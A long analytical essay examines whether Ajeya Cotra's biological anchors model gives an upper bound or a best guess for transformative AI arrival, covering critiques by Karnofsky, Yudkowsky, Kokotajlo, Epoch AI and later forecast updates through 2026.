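However, assuming that the two routes are independent makes the bound look more secure than it is. If transformative AI turns out to need little computation, both routes will probably succeed early, and if it is very hard, both may fail. In the extreme case, a cheaper route succeeds by 2050 only where the big-model route does too, so even a 30% chance of a cheaper route adds nothing, and the chance of arrival stays at 40%. Whatever the correlation, the bound holds only if a cheaper route succeeds in at least a tenth of the 60% of cases where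 the big-model route has not delivered by 2050.

The balance between delays and routes that need less compute also changes over time. Cotra's model gives an 8% chance of affordability by 2030 and 10% by 2031. At that rate of increase, a five-year delay could remove most of the 10%, and routes that need less compute would have to make up the loss for the figure to hold. Late in the century, hardware and algorithms in the model reach their caps, and the budget grows only with the economy, at 3% a year. Five more years add about 16% to the budget, which hardly matters when estimates of the compute required span more than twenty orders of magnitude. A five-year delay then barely lowers the probability, so even a small chance of a route that needs less compute is enough to make the model's figure too low. This fits Cotra's expectation that the model overstates the chance of transformative AI in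 the near term and understates it later.

The bound is even looser at the top of the curve. In the 10% of cases where no anchor suffices, the model assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century, although an entirely different route might still succeed.

### A limit on computation and a limit on the date

Someone who knew for certain that 10³⁵ FLOP was enough with 2020 algorithms would still need forecasts of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending to estimate when anyone could afford enough compute. Hadshar kept the compute requirement the same but replaced those forecasts with the superforecasters', which made the median affordability date nearly forty years later.

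*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023) reduces the framework to its upper bound. It assumes that computing power will be the main bottleneck and that AI companies will not be much less efficient than nature at turning computation into intelligence. If both assumptions hold, companies will be able to build human-level AI by the time they have about as much computation as nature used to produce human brains. The first assumption rules out a long delay from anything else, such as a lack of data.

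This version drops the neural network and genome anchors, so it doesn't depend on deep learning. It also ignores algorithmic progress. Today's algorithms would probably be very wasteful compared with nature if they had to use the enormous budgets of the 2040s, but companies will have better algorithms by then. The post assumes these two effects cancel out, which Cotra considered reasonable.

The dates still depend on spending. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold every year until 2100, and spending on one run levels off near $100 billion, the largest run in 2100 will use about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP. If spending levels off at $1 billion, it will use about 3 × 10³⁶. The post estimates that repeating the evolution of *Homo sapiens* would take 10³⁵ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and repeating that of mammals 10³⁹ to 10⁴³, which is more than even the $100 billion run could provide. The post therefore concludes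 only that human-level AI this century is "somewhat likely" if companies are as inefficient as evolution and computation keeps getting cheaper at the current rate.

### Karnofsky's bounds

In his 2021 essay, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but defended the whole framework as a way of bounding dates. As he understood it, a climate model estimates every major factor that affects the temperature and combines them into a prediction. Cotra's model, by contrast, leaves out factors that people can already identify and that will almost certainly matter, so he didn't think it could pinpoint a year. He thought it could still show which probabilities were hard to defend.

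| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He would be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. By then, on the report's projections, companies would be "swimming in compute", with enough for the largest training runs anyone could plausibly need. Extending the simplified 2050 calculation to 2060, without caps on prices or algorithms, gives a budget of about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP in 2020 terms, which exceeds even the long-horizon median. Researchers would also have had 40 years to solve other problems, about as long as the time between the Apple IIe and his essay.

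Karnofsky would usually translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he reduced it to 50% here because he thought that anyone predicting something so momentous carries a significant burden of proof. He would be significantly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2100, because a project should by then be able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history had performed, and because 80 years was longer than programmable digital computers had existed. He still put the probability of arrival by then at only two in three.

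His figures are lower than those from Cotra's model, which he summarises as about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. If the output were a lower bound on the probability of arrival, his figure for 2100 should have been at least 80%. He said that intellectually he leaned towards thinking the report too conservative, but preferred to err on the side of caution.

"Bounding" in his essay therefore means limiting the range of reasonable opinion in both directions. Only the low end of each probability range works as an upper bound on the date, and for 2060 that is just a 25% chance of arrival. The high ends have a different basis. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he said that most of his case against earlier dates was the lack of strong arguments for them, together with the burden of proof. He added that Cotra's report should not change the mind of someone who expected transformative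 AI soon for unrelated reasons. This is consistent with an upper bound, since knowing the latest likely date for something gives no reason to think it won't happen much earlier.

### A trillion times more computing power

Karnofsky referred readers to Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) for a picture of abundant computing power (an OOM is an order of magnitude). Kokotajlo imagines that in 2016 a fairy makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. DeepMind then trains a successor to AlphaStar with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, and OpenAI does the same for GPT-3. He asks how likely it is that someone would develop transformative AI by the end of 2020.

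The question is how likely 10³⁵ FLOP is to be enough with the methods of 2020, which corresponds directly to an input in Cotra's model. The median of her distribution is roughly 10³⁵ FLOP, so her answer is about 50%. Kokotajlo's was 90%. He would have said 99% if he had relied only on his own reasoning and hadn't allowed for unknown problems or other people's disagreement.

He reached this answer by listing projects that could use the computation. The first, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain. It practises on all 30,000 games in an online store, which takes about 10³⁴ FLOP, and uses the rest of the computation to predict text, images and video. Another starts with "GPT-7", a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Its developers link many copies into bureaucracies that divide up tasks and check one another's work, then run 50,000 of these bureaucracies, keep the best,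 and repeat.

A third project simulates evolution in a virtual world, though it would have to use a millionth of the computation Cotra estimates for real evolution. A fourth searches for engineering designs by trying 1,000 variations over 1,000 generations, in simulations that use a million times more computation than current ones. The last simulates a brain for a year from an imperfect scan, which takes about 10²⁵ FLOP per run. It adjusts the simulation across ten billion runs until something intelligent emerges.

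Kokotajlo thought each of the five would probably produce something transformative within five years. Only one has to succeed, and as in the upper-bound argument, having more ways to use a given amount of computation makes it less likely that they all fail. He estimated that someone who raises the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough from 50% to 80% should move the median date about ten years earlier, to around 2040.

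The five projects could fail together, however. OmegaStar and the GPT-7 bureaucracies would both stall if neural networks stopped improving as they grow. Nobody had evidence of what 50,000 generations of competing bureaucracies would produce, and Kokotajlo called the post subjective and "hand-wavy". Accepting his 90% also moves the affordability date earlier without strengthening the argument's logic, because it remains just as open whether delays or routes that need less compute will matter more.

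### Evolution as a ceiling

The evolution anchor assumes more computation than any other anchor in the model. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so a project that could repeat all of its computation ought to have enough to do the same. Karnofsky's confidence about 2100 and the first step in Cotra's weighting were both based on this argument. Karnofsky considered the anchor very conservative, because machine learning can progress much faster than natural selection. Taken by itself, the anchor gives about a 50% chance that the computation will be affordable by 2090, and that probability barely rises afterward.

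Cotra's figure of 10²⁵ FLOP/s over 10¹⁶ seconds assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that their nervous systems averaged about 10,000 FLOP/s each, like a nematode worm's. This counts only the computation inside nervous systems. The forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that an animal's neurons respond to its surroundings, so repeating evolution would require simulating the surroundings too. Simulating the board for a Go-playing program takes almost no compute, but simulating a world in which intelligence can evolve might take much more.

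The extra computation depends on how detailed the world has to be. Giving the surroundings as much computation as the neurons would only double the total. That would provide about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s for every ten-metre-square plot of the Earth's surface, more than the recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft can deliver. But it would provide only 10,000 FLOP/s for each of 10²¹ worms, far too little to simulate a worm's surroundings in any detail. Simulating every atom would be hopeless, because 10⁴⁴ atoms at one operation per atom per second would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

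Designers could also search more efficiently than evolution did. Cotra pointed out that the number of animals alive depends on how many a habitat can support, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need. Natural selection is also noisy, since a clever animal can die by accident, whereas designers could test directly for the abilities they wanted. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains easy to maintain and rewarding animals that solve puzzles. He compared this with dog breeding, which changes animals much faster than evolution in the wild. Nobody has shown whether these methods would save more computation than simulating the world would add.

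A selection effect also weakens the upper bound. Evolution must have produced intelligence on any planet where someone asks how much computation it needed. If most planets with animals never produce intelligence, Earth was lucky, and a project that repeated Earth's history once would probably fail.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's objection but made little progress, so they looked for an upper bound from physics instead. They converted the energy the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP. This gave at most 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the energy efficiency of the human brain, and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the whole body. Both are slightly below Cotra's 10⁴¹.

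Their figures depend heavily on how much sunlight they count. The Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, and a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses about 20 watts. If all the sunlight over 10¹⁶ seconds had powered brains, the total would be about 10⁴⁷ FLOP, a million times their ceiling. An energy limit also doesn't answer Sempere's objection, because it only limits the computation living things could have performed, and simulating a physical process on a computer can take far more energy than the process itself.

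The objection has little effect on Cotra's curve. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, and only about half of its distribution is affordable by 2100. If simulating the environment made the anchor entirely unaffordable, her probability for 2100 would fall from 78% to about 73%, and her probability for 2050 would hardly change. The objection matters much more to people who doubt that current methods will scale and who accept a date this century only because a project could, at worst, repeat evolution.

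### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI later developed the Direct Approach, an upper bound that uses no biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, assume that if experts cannot tell a model's work from a person's, the model is at least as competent as the person. The reverse is not true, since a program can play excellent Go in a style that nobody would mistake for human. Imitating people perfectly may therefore be harder than matching their ability, and the computation needed to imitate them is an upper bound on the computation needed to match their ability.

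They measure imitation by how much text a judge has to read before spotting the machine. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The loss cannot fall below a certain floor, because human writing is never fully predictable. The gap between the loss and this floor measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge. For a judge who starts with even odds and wants to be 90% sure, the relation is approximately:

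> tokens needed ≈ slowdown × ln 9 ÷ (loss − lowest possible loss)

The slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge. Published scaling laws predict how the loss falls as training computation grows. Under the law that Barnett and Besiroglu used, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much computation.

Epoch AI assumed a slowdown of about 53 and a task in which the machine has to pass as human for about 21,000 tokens, several times the length of a typical scientific paper. With those central values, the gap has to be about 0.0055, and reaching it takes on the order of 10³⁴ FLOP. This is close to Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor, although the two methods have almost nothing in common. However, both inputs are guesses, and the estimate assumes that the scaling law holds for about ten orders of magnitude beyond the models used to fit it.

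Barnett and Besiroglu called their distribution "technically a (soft) upper bound". Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, suggested describing the result as a forecast of an upper bound on the computation needed, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold. Under that description, the result limits an amount of computation and does not by itself give a year.

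When Epoch AI turned the method into an interactive forecast of dates, it adjusted the bound to make it more like a central estimate. It cut each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, in orders of magnitude, by two sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. It also lowered the probability of requirements that existing models had already met without being transformative. Combining the adjusted requirements with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100, with a median of 2029.

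Because of the adjustment, these yearly probabilities are not lower bounds, even though the method began with an upper bound on computation. The forecast also assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as a project can afford enough computation, so it could be too early as well as too late. Epoch AI presented the figures as what a well-informed extrapolation would predict and said they were not its authors' all-things-considered views.

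## Reading the median as a best guess for arrival

Delays would make transformative AI (TAI) arrive after the affordability date, while cheaper routes would make it arrive sooner. In 2020, Cotra declined to say which effect was stronger. She wrote that "for now" it was most reasonable to read her probabilities as a "rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed", neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. On this reading, there is about an even chance that TAI will exist by 2050.

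Karnofsky quoted the passage in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, along with Cotra's admission that she was "mentally running together" many considerations that a fully transparent analysis would handle separately. The report was also a draft that Open Philanthropy warned it might edit substantially as comments came in, which fits the words "for now".

### The case for a central estimate

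Cotra told Filan that she was trying to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, and that she used affordability because it was concrete enough to yield a median. In a guide that Cotra commented on in detail, Epoch AI also treats computing power as a proxy for when developers will build transformative AI.

Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, also needed an arrival date. It cared most about whether anyone could make a convincing case for a probability in the tens of per cent that the AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If so, it would put more money into AI risk and could back specific research on existing methods and institutions. If Cotra had found no plausible story for arrival within 30 years, she would have expected a shift towards slower work, such as supporting high-school students who might become researchers decades later. Such a funder cares about when somebody can buy enough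 computing power mainly as evidence of when the AI will arrive.

The median is also a sensible default if nobody knows which way to correct it. Delays would push arrival later than the model's output and cheaper routes to AI would bring it forward, but nobody has measured either effect. Cotra also wanted to fill a gap in the existing forecasts, which she thought fell into two clusters. Some people expected human-level AI any day because a computer as powerful as a brain had become cheap, while others thought deep learning would never get there and guessed something like 70 years. A central estimate with a wide spread gave a reason to put more probability on the dates in between.

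She used the figures this way herself. In 2022, she said that the report's estimates had been roughly her all-things-considered probabilities in 2020, because no other approach to the question had changed them much. Her numbers still varied a good deal from day to day and with the wording of the question.

Karnofsky nevertheless thought Cotra mostly agreed with his reading of the forecast as a bound. The two positions are compatible because the big-model argument gives a soft upper bound, and correcting that bound gives the central estimate. Astral Codex Ten calls the result a compromise.

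### From 2052 to 2050

Cotra judged that the reasons to expect earlier and later arrival roughly cancelled out near the median, so she kept the model's date, rounding it from 2052 to 2050. On her curve, the cumulative probability rises by about three percentage points between those two years.

She also asked how far different inputs could plausibly move the median, and got a range from 2040 on the most aggressive view to 2080 on the most conservative. These are alternative medians, so someone who accepts 2080 still thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI before then. The range extends 28 years after 2052 but only 12 years before it. Moving the date by two years has no practical significance within a 40-year range, so the more important claim is that the corrections roughly cancel out.

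### Where the errors could balance

Cotra considers the model's probability too high for a year like 2025 and too low for a year like 2075. If both judgements are right, the overestimate must become an underestimate somewhere in between, but that could happen in 2035 or 2065 as easily as in 2050. Although 2050 is the midpoint of her two years, it has no special meaning, because she chose them as examples of the near and distant future.

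The model gives an 18% chance that the computing power will be affordable by 2036, and her own estimate of the chance of arrival by then was about 15%. For 2050, the model gives 47% and she said 50%. On these figures, the correction changes sign between 2036 and 2050, before the median. But both gaps are only three points, and 15 and 50 are round numbers, so rounding alone may explain them.

Another way to test the cancellation is to extend the earlier example, in which the big-model route succeeds exactly five years after it becomes affordable. Suppose cheaper routes have had the same small chance of succeeding each year since 2020, independently of the big-model route. The probability that the big-model route is affordable is 18% by 2036 and 47% by 2050, from the model, and 40% by 2045, from the earlier example, with straight lines between these points.

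| Yearly chance of a cheaper route | Chance of arrival by 2050 | Median arrival date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 43% | 2055 |
| 0.6% | 50% | 2050 |
| 1% | 56% | 2048 |

Nobody can tell whether the yearly chance of a shortcut is 0.2% or 1%, so there is little support for the claim that the errors balance near 2050. At 0.6% a year, they balance around 2036, and the model's probability is already too low by 2050. At 0.2%, they balance only after 2050. The median still stays within about five years of 2050 in every row, because a short delay and a small yearly chance of a shortcut have effects of similar size over thirty years. Cotra's date is therefore better supported than her argument that the errors balance there.

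The median is less reliable as a best guess if the assumptions change. If cheaper routes succeed only in cases where the big-model route has already delivered, they don't offset delays, and a five-year delay moves the median from 2052 to 2057. One reader of Cotra's 2022 update asked what would happen if regulation delayed AI by 20 years. Her report had not tried to model outside events that halt normal progress. An affordability forecast can leave out such events by assuming business as usual, but a best guess for arrival has to include some probability of them.

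### The burden of proof

In Shah's summary of the draft, reasons for later arrival, such as missing data, cancel out reasons for earlier arrival, such as cheaper routes. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* instead says that Cotra saw the median as structurally likely to be too late, then adjusted toward later dates for several reasons, including a general burden of proof on anyone who predicts something so momentous.

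If delays and cheaper routes already cancel, a further adjustment for the burden of proof should push the date past 2052. If cheaper routes have the stronger effect, as the upper-bound argument implies, the estimate is as late as 2050 only because of the burden of proof. Cotra's text is closer to Karnofsky's account. She first concludes that her probabilities should be underestimates. She then allows for sources of distortion, many of which push the figures up, and says it is "fairly unclear" whether the probabilities are underestimates.

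Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers still thought the figures were too low, so people who had discussed the model in detail disagreed about whether its output was a central estimate.

A forecast can legitimately include a burden of proof if it stands for a prior, meaning what someone would have believed without the model. Karnofsky saw the report as a way to move people from the conventional view, which for most is that nothing like this is close to happening. He reduced the probability of arrival by 2060 from 60–65% to 50%. Giving two thirds of the weight to a 65% estimate and one third to a prior of 20% would produce the same 50%. But Karnofsky did not derive his reduction from a prior, so nobody can check whether it was the right size.

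He said that he and Cotra both leaned towards later dates than the report alone would suggest, and that he leaned further than she did. His median was about 2060. He also knew several people who had used the same analysis to reach medians of 15 years or less.

The adjustment might reflect a habit of choosing later dates more than any evidence about 2050. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI between 2010 and 2020, based on the computing power of the brain. Karnofsky thought that if he or Cotra had discussed the forecast with Moravec in 1990, the same habit would have led them to choose a later date. A later date would have been more accurate, since 2020 passed without such AI. But a habit of moving every forecast later will also make some forecasts less accurate.

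It may also count some caution twice. Cotra had already reserved 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors suffices, cautiously treated the long horizon as the default, and removed probability from the lowest compute requirements. A forecaster who wants to persuade sceptics has good reason to choose the more cautious number at each step. A best guess should be as likely to be too late as too early, and these choices make it more likely to be too late unless something offsets them.

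### The output as a personal timeline

Rohin Shah filled in Cotra's spreadsheet himself and, after a few changes, adopted the resulting curve as his own timeline for transformative AI, with a median of about 2055. He said he rarely found a quantitative model convincing enough to use its output this way, and would normally just let it inform his intuitions.

Some of his changes moved the date earlier and others moved it later. He dropped the genome anchor because he doubted that a model with so few parameters would follow the usual relation between size and training data. He raised the weight on the short-horizon anchor from 20% to 30% and on the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 40%, and cut the weight on the long-horizon anchor from 15% to 10%. Even if a scientist needs a year to produce one useful data point, he argued, a year of 40-hour weeks is only about 2,000 hours, or 7 million seconds.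 That is near the bottom of the long-horizon range, and he thought it was still a large overestimate. These changes lowered the estimated cost of training, but his lower forecast for spending and his allowance for practical obstacles made the date later, and he ended up three years after Cotra's 2052. Because he reached a similar date through offsetting changes, the agreement between them is weaker support for her estimate than it first appears.

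Marius Hobbhahn published his own belief separately from his best-guess version of the model. He called it an "independent impression", and it accounted for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics, economic disruption and unforeseen problems.

| Hobbhahn's estimate | 10% by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with his best-guess inputs | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Independent impression | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |

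He thought the outside considerations did not cancel out. They moved the median five years later, and the other dates by three and six years. He could not enter wars or pandemics into the spreadsheet directly, so he changed the anchor weights until the curve looked right to him, and he told readers to ignore those weights and look only at the final distribution. This is more candid than calling the model's own output a best guess, but readers can no longer use the spreadsheet to understand why the result came out as it did.

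He did not hold either median for long. In December 2023 he wrote that he now expected artificial general intelligence by 2030. He was less sure about transformative AI, because he had conflicting beliefs about how the economy would respond.

### Cotra's 2022 update

In 2022, two years after finishing most of the work on the report, Cotra published new personal timelines.

| Probability of transformative AI | Her view in 2020 | Her view in 2022 |
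|---|---|---|
| 10% | by about 2032 | by about 2026 |
| 15% | by 2036 | by 2030 |
| 50% | by about 2050 | by about 2040 |
| 60% | by about 2064 | by 2050 |

She also raised her probability for arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%. All of these dates are for arrival, but most of her reasons were about the cost of training.

The first reason Cotra gave was that she now required less of the model. She had originally pictured one that could do almost anything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought that automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly produce better ones. For example, if researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, systems that made the whole field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. A system that automates a single field can also be smaller, and Cotra thought machine-learning research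 was particularly suited to training with quick feedback.

The lower bar also weakened her main argument for long horizons, which was that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that anyone could cheaply train a model to do this. She had come to think that the first transformative models might not need this ability, because they could speed up AI research by doing work similar to their training.

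She therefore gave substantial weight to a model that takes about as much compute to train as a brain-sized language model. Her short-horizon anchor had assumed an average horizon of about 32 subjective seconds, whereas a language model's horizon is about one second. All else equal, the shorter horizon reduces training compute by a factor of 32.

Some of the changes were simple corrections. A dollar in 2020 had bought nearly ten times as much useful computation as she had assumed. At the pace used in the simplified calculation for 2050, a factor of ten corresponds to about four years. She also allowed for the possibility that profitable AI products could attract more investment in chips and algorithms, and that early systems could automate some of the research.

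Each of these changes would bring the affordability date forward if a user entered it in the spreadsheet. She therefore revised her belief about arrival largely by revising the inputs to affordability. Her other evidence was more general. Deep learning had gone two more years without stalling, which made her modestly more confident that scaling it up could work at all, and progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

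Readers found it odd that the new numbers imply a chance of about 3.75% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the following decade. Cotra replied that companies were increasing their spending on training very quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so. If transformative AI had not come by the 2040s or 2050s, budgets would grow more slowly, and so would the probability. One reader agreed that growth would slow but pointed out that nobody could be sure it would slow right around 2040. Cotra also conceded that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high.

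She acknowledged influences on her forecast that had nothing to do with computation. A large change would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to update too slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues expected transformative AI soon. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early, though she thought most people in the world would have said the opposite.

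### Her forecasts in 2026

Cotra's best guess of 2050 dates from 2020. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, she said that AI would be better than any human expert at every remote computer task "probably in the early 2030s." This was still later than many people in the industry expected. She recalled a panel where seven or eight participants thought that AI would more likely than not be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, but she did not raise her hand.

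The AI she describes, which beats experts, is also a more demanding milestone than transformative AI. She had told Filan that a transformative model could be somewhat less capable overall than a person. Her best guess for transformative AI, as she defined it in 2020, should therefore be no later than the early 2030s, nearly two decades before the date in her report.

These forecasts rest on different evidence, mostly trends in what AI systems can do. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. By this she meant that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the leading expert in every field. She thought the year would probably bring nothing so extreme.

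Within two months, some of her other January predictions already looked too cautious. One was about the time horizon, a measure from METR, the evaluation organisation where she now works. It is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI system completes about half the time. The record in January was about five hours, and Cotra had predicted 24 hours by December. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model released in February reached about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. She raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours. She kept the chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at around 10% and thought it much more likely within three to five years, but she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out sooner.

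By November, the evidence was about AI research itself. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's policy, acceleration is dramatic when AI causes capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that the company had probably reached that threshold. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

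That statement is conditional and does not give a new median. Other forecasters used the same findings to forecast a date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the group's most bullish member, had until then given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

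## The objection that the calculation bounds nothing

The date when a project can afford the computation is an upper bound on the arrival date only if some method would work with that much computation. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky doubted that Cotra had such a method. He thought the big-model route would probably fail, so the affordability date set no limit on when transformative AI would arrive. He also thought her median was too late, which may seem to contradict this objection.

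The essay is a dialogue in which a version of Yudkowsky argues with forecasters from 1988 onwards and finally with a character called OpenPhil. Yudkowsky wrote OpenPhil's lines, so they are not Open Philanthropy's answers. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and Cotra writes about transformative AI, but the argument is the same for both.

### One curve out of three

According to Yudkowsky, the timing of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at a given level of knowledge. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, and AGI becomes possible when the rising supply of computing power meets it. He was confident this would happen eventually. But forecasters can graph only the supply, and they can't predict the date without knowing both other factors.

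Yudkowsky illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. If the law is exactly true, a forecaster who guesses that the minimum is now 200 and that the cleverest living person has an IQ of 190 will predict danger in 15 years. But the forecaster made up the 200, and guessing it in five different ways with wide margins of error doesn't help. Yudkowsky regarded Cotra's anchors as guesses of the same kind.

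Cotra's model does include growing knowledge, since better algorithms halve its compute requirement every few years. Yudkowsky objected that developers would look for something else to build rather than spend thirty years learning to train the same brain-sized network with less computation. He also applied Cotra's rate of improvement to the past. At that rate, methods from 2006 should match any deep learning result of 2021 with about fifty times as much computation, and should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much as DeepMind's program AlphaGo used. He found this hard to believe, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to get networks of more than a few layers to train.

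Cotra answered in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay by explaining what she meant by a year's compute requirement. She imagines a good team, about the size of AlphaGo's, with a few years to work on the task and as much computation as it wants to buy. The requirement is the amount of computation that the team's best plan would use. She thought that, on this definition, a team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation, though she wasn't sure how much more. The definition makes the Go example less damaging, but it also makes her estimate harder to check, since nobody can test what a team in 2006 would have done with unlimited computation. It is useful for the upper bound because it means the bound doesn't depend on any particular design that existed in 2020.

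### Moravec's supercomputer and the 20-watt brain

Yudkowsky's main historical example is Hans Moravec. Moravec extrapolated from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, to estimate that a whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and one did in 2008, but human-level AI didn't follow. In the dialogue, the fictional Moravec points out that even a thousandfold error would shift his date by only ten years. His arithmetic was fine, but he had no reason to think that people with that much computing power would know how to turn it into intelligence.

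One reply is that Moravec left out the computation needed for training, which Cotra included. Yudkowsky answers that nobody in 1988 could have known to include it. Programmers at the time wrote a chess program and ran it. Using millions of times more computation to train a system than to run it became normal only with deep learning. A forecaster in 2020 could be missing something just as large about the methods of 2040.

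The example is open to dispute. Commenters, including Paul Christiano, found a later date in Moravec's book *Mind Children*. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer to reach it only by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. On that reading, his forecast hasn't failed yet. Karnofsky accepted Yudkowsky's dates of 2010 to 2020 and still thought the forecast impressive for 1988.

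Yudkowsky's other example is energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Chips and neurons use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing FLOP seems more sensible only because nobody knows how a brain turns computation into thought, so nobody can see how bad the comparison is.

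In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky says he would be interested in watts if they behaved as computation does. For instance, AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's power consumption, and start succeeding at vision and speech just as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This is a fair answer to the charge that FLOP are an arbitrary choice. It is weaker support for an upper bound, because the pattern may not extend from insect-like abilities and speech recognition to the work of scientists.

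Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point with ships. A Victorian scientist notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that a ship as big as the moon could do so too. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long. If ships double in length every 18 years and the scientist underestimates the moon's size by a factor of ten, the predicted date for spaceships is 2052. The author admits to fudging the numbers to get that year, and answers the objection by arguing that computation, unlike length, can partly replace knowledge. People with no idea how to design a mind could in principle rerun evolution until something clever appeared.

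### Platt's law

Yudkowsky also cites Platt's law, according to which every forecast of strong AI puts it thirty years away. Cotra's median forecast, made in 2020, was 2050. If thirty years is just what sounds reasonable to forecasters, and the model has enough adjustable inputs to produce that figure, then the median reflects Cotra's sense of what is reasonable. In that case it is useless as either an upper bound or a best guess.

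The writer Charles Platt seems to have said something different. According to the 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* by Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. That describes how long people had been forecasting, not how far ahead they looked. The data fit the popular version only loosely. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past predictions, and it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would be for more than thirty years ahead. When he left out predictions of dates after 2100, the median was 25 years.

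Karnofsky objected that Cotra's analysis had led people to median estimates ranging from under 15 years to 40 years, so it didn't force anyone to answer 30. The range shows that the model has no built-in answer, but it also fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that people choose inputs to suit a date they already find plausible.

### A method that might stop improving

Late in the dialogue, the OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation needed. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the design would work at all, an assumption he calls "not only tentative but probably false".

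He imagined taking the exact GPT architecture, scaling it up to the size Cotra calculated for a human brain, and training it by gradient descent as people practised it in 2021. He mostly suspected that its error would stop falling not far beyond the level of GPT-3, and that it would behave like GPT-4 "but not much better". OpenAI hadn't released GPT-4 at the time, so the name stood for the next step up. If he was right, the affordability date is only the year in which somebody can buy a very expensive model that falls short of transformative AI.

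Earlier methods had reached a point where more computation helped little. In 2007, the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the results of 107 models. With the methods of the time, one much larger model wouldn't have been much better, and averaging was about the best use anyone had for extra computation. Deep learning had improved with every increase in computation so far, but Yudkowsky noted that this was a recent development and might not last.

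He also doubted that Cotra's inputs, such as the number of parameters, would apply to whatever design succeeds first. An important part of the first AGI might not be a neural network. Or the system might learn while it thinks, as Yudkowsky had expected in 1999, in which case it would have no separate training run whose cost could be estimated.

These doubts don't weaken the upper bound, which still holds if a different design succeeds first. The levelling-off claim would undermine it if true, because the calculation would then give the price of a big model that doesn't work.

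### Karnofsky's reply and Shimi's rejoinder

Karnofsky thought most of the essay attacked the assumption that developers will keep using today's methods, an assumption that an upper bound doesn't need. He found only one passage about the bound itself, the exchange about levelling off, and he disagreed with it. He thought something close to the GPT architecture, though not that exact architecture, was a "strong contender" to produce transformative AI, especially with decades more to develop new ideas and training environments. He replaced Yudkowsky's "probably false" with "tentative and probably true".

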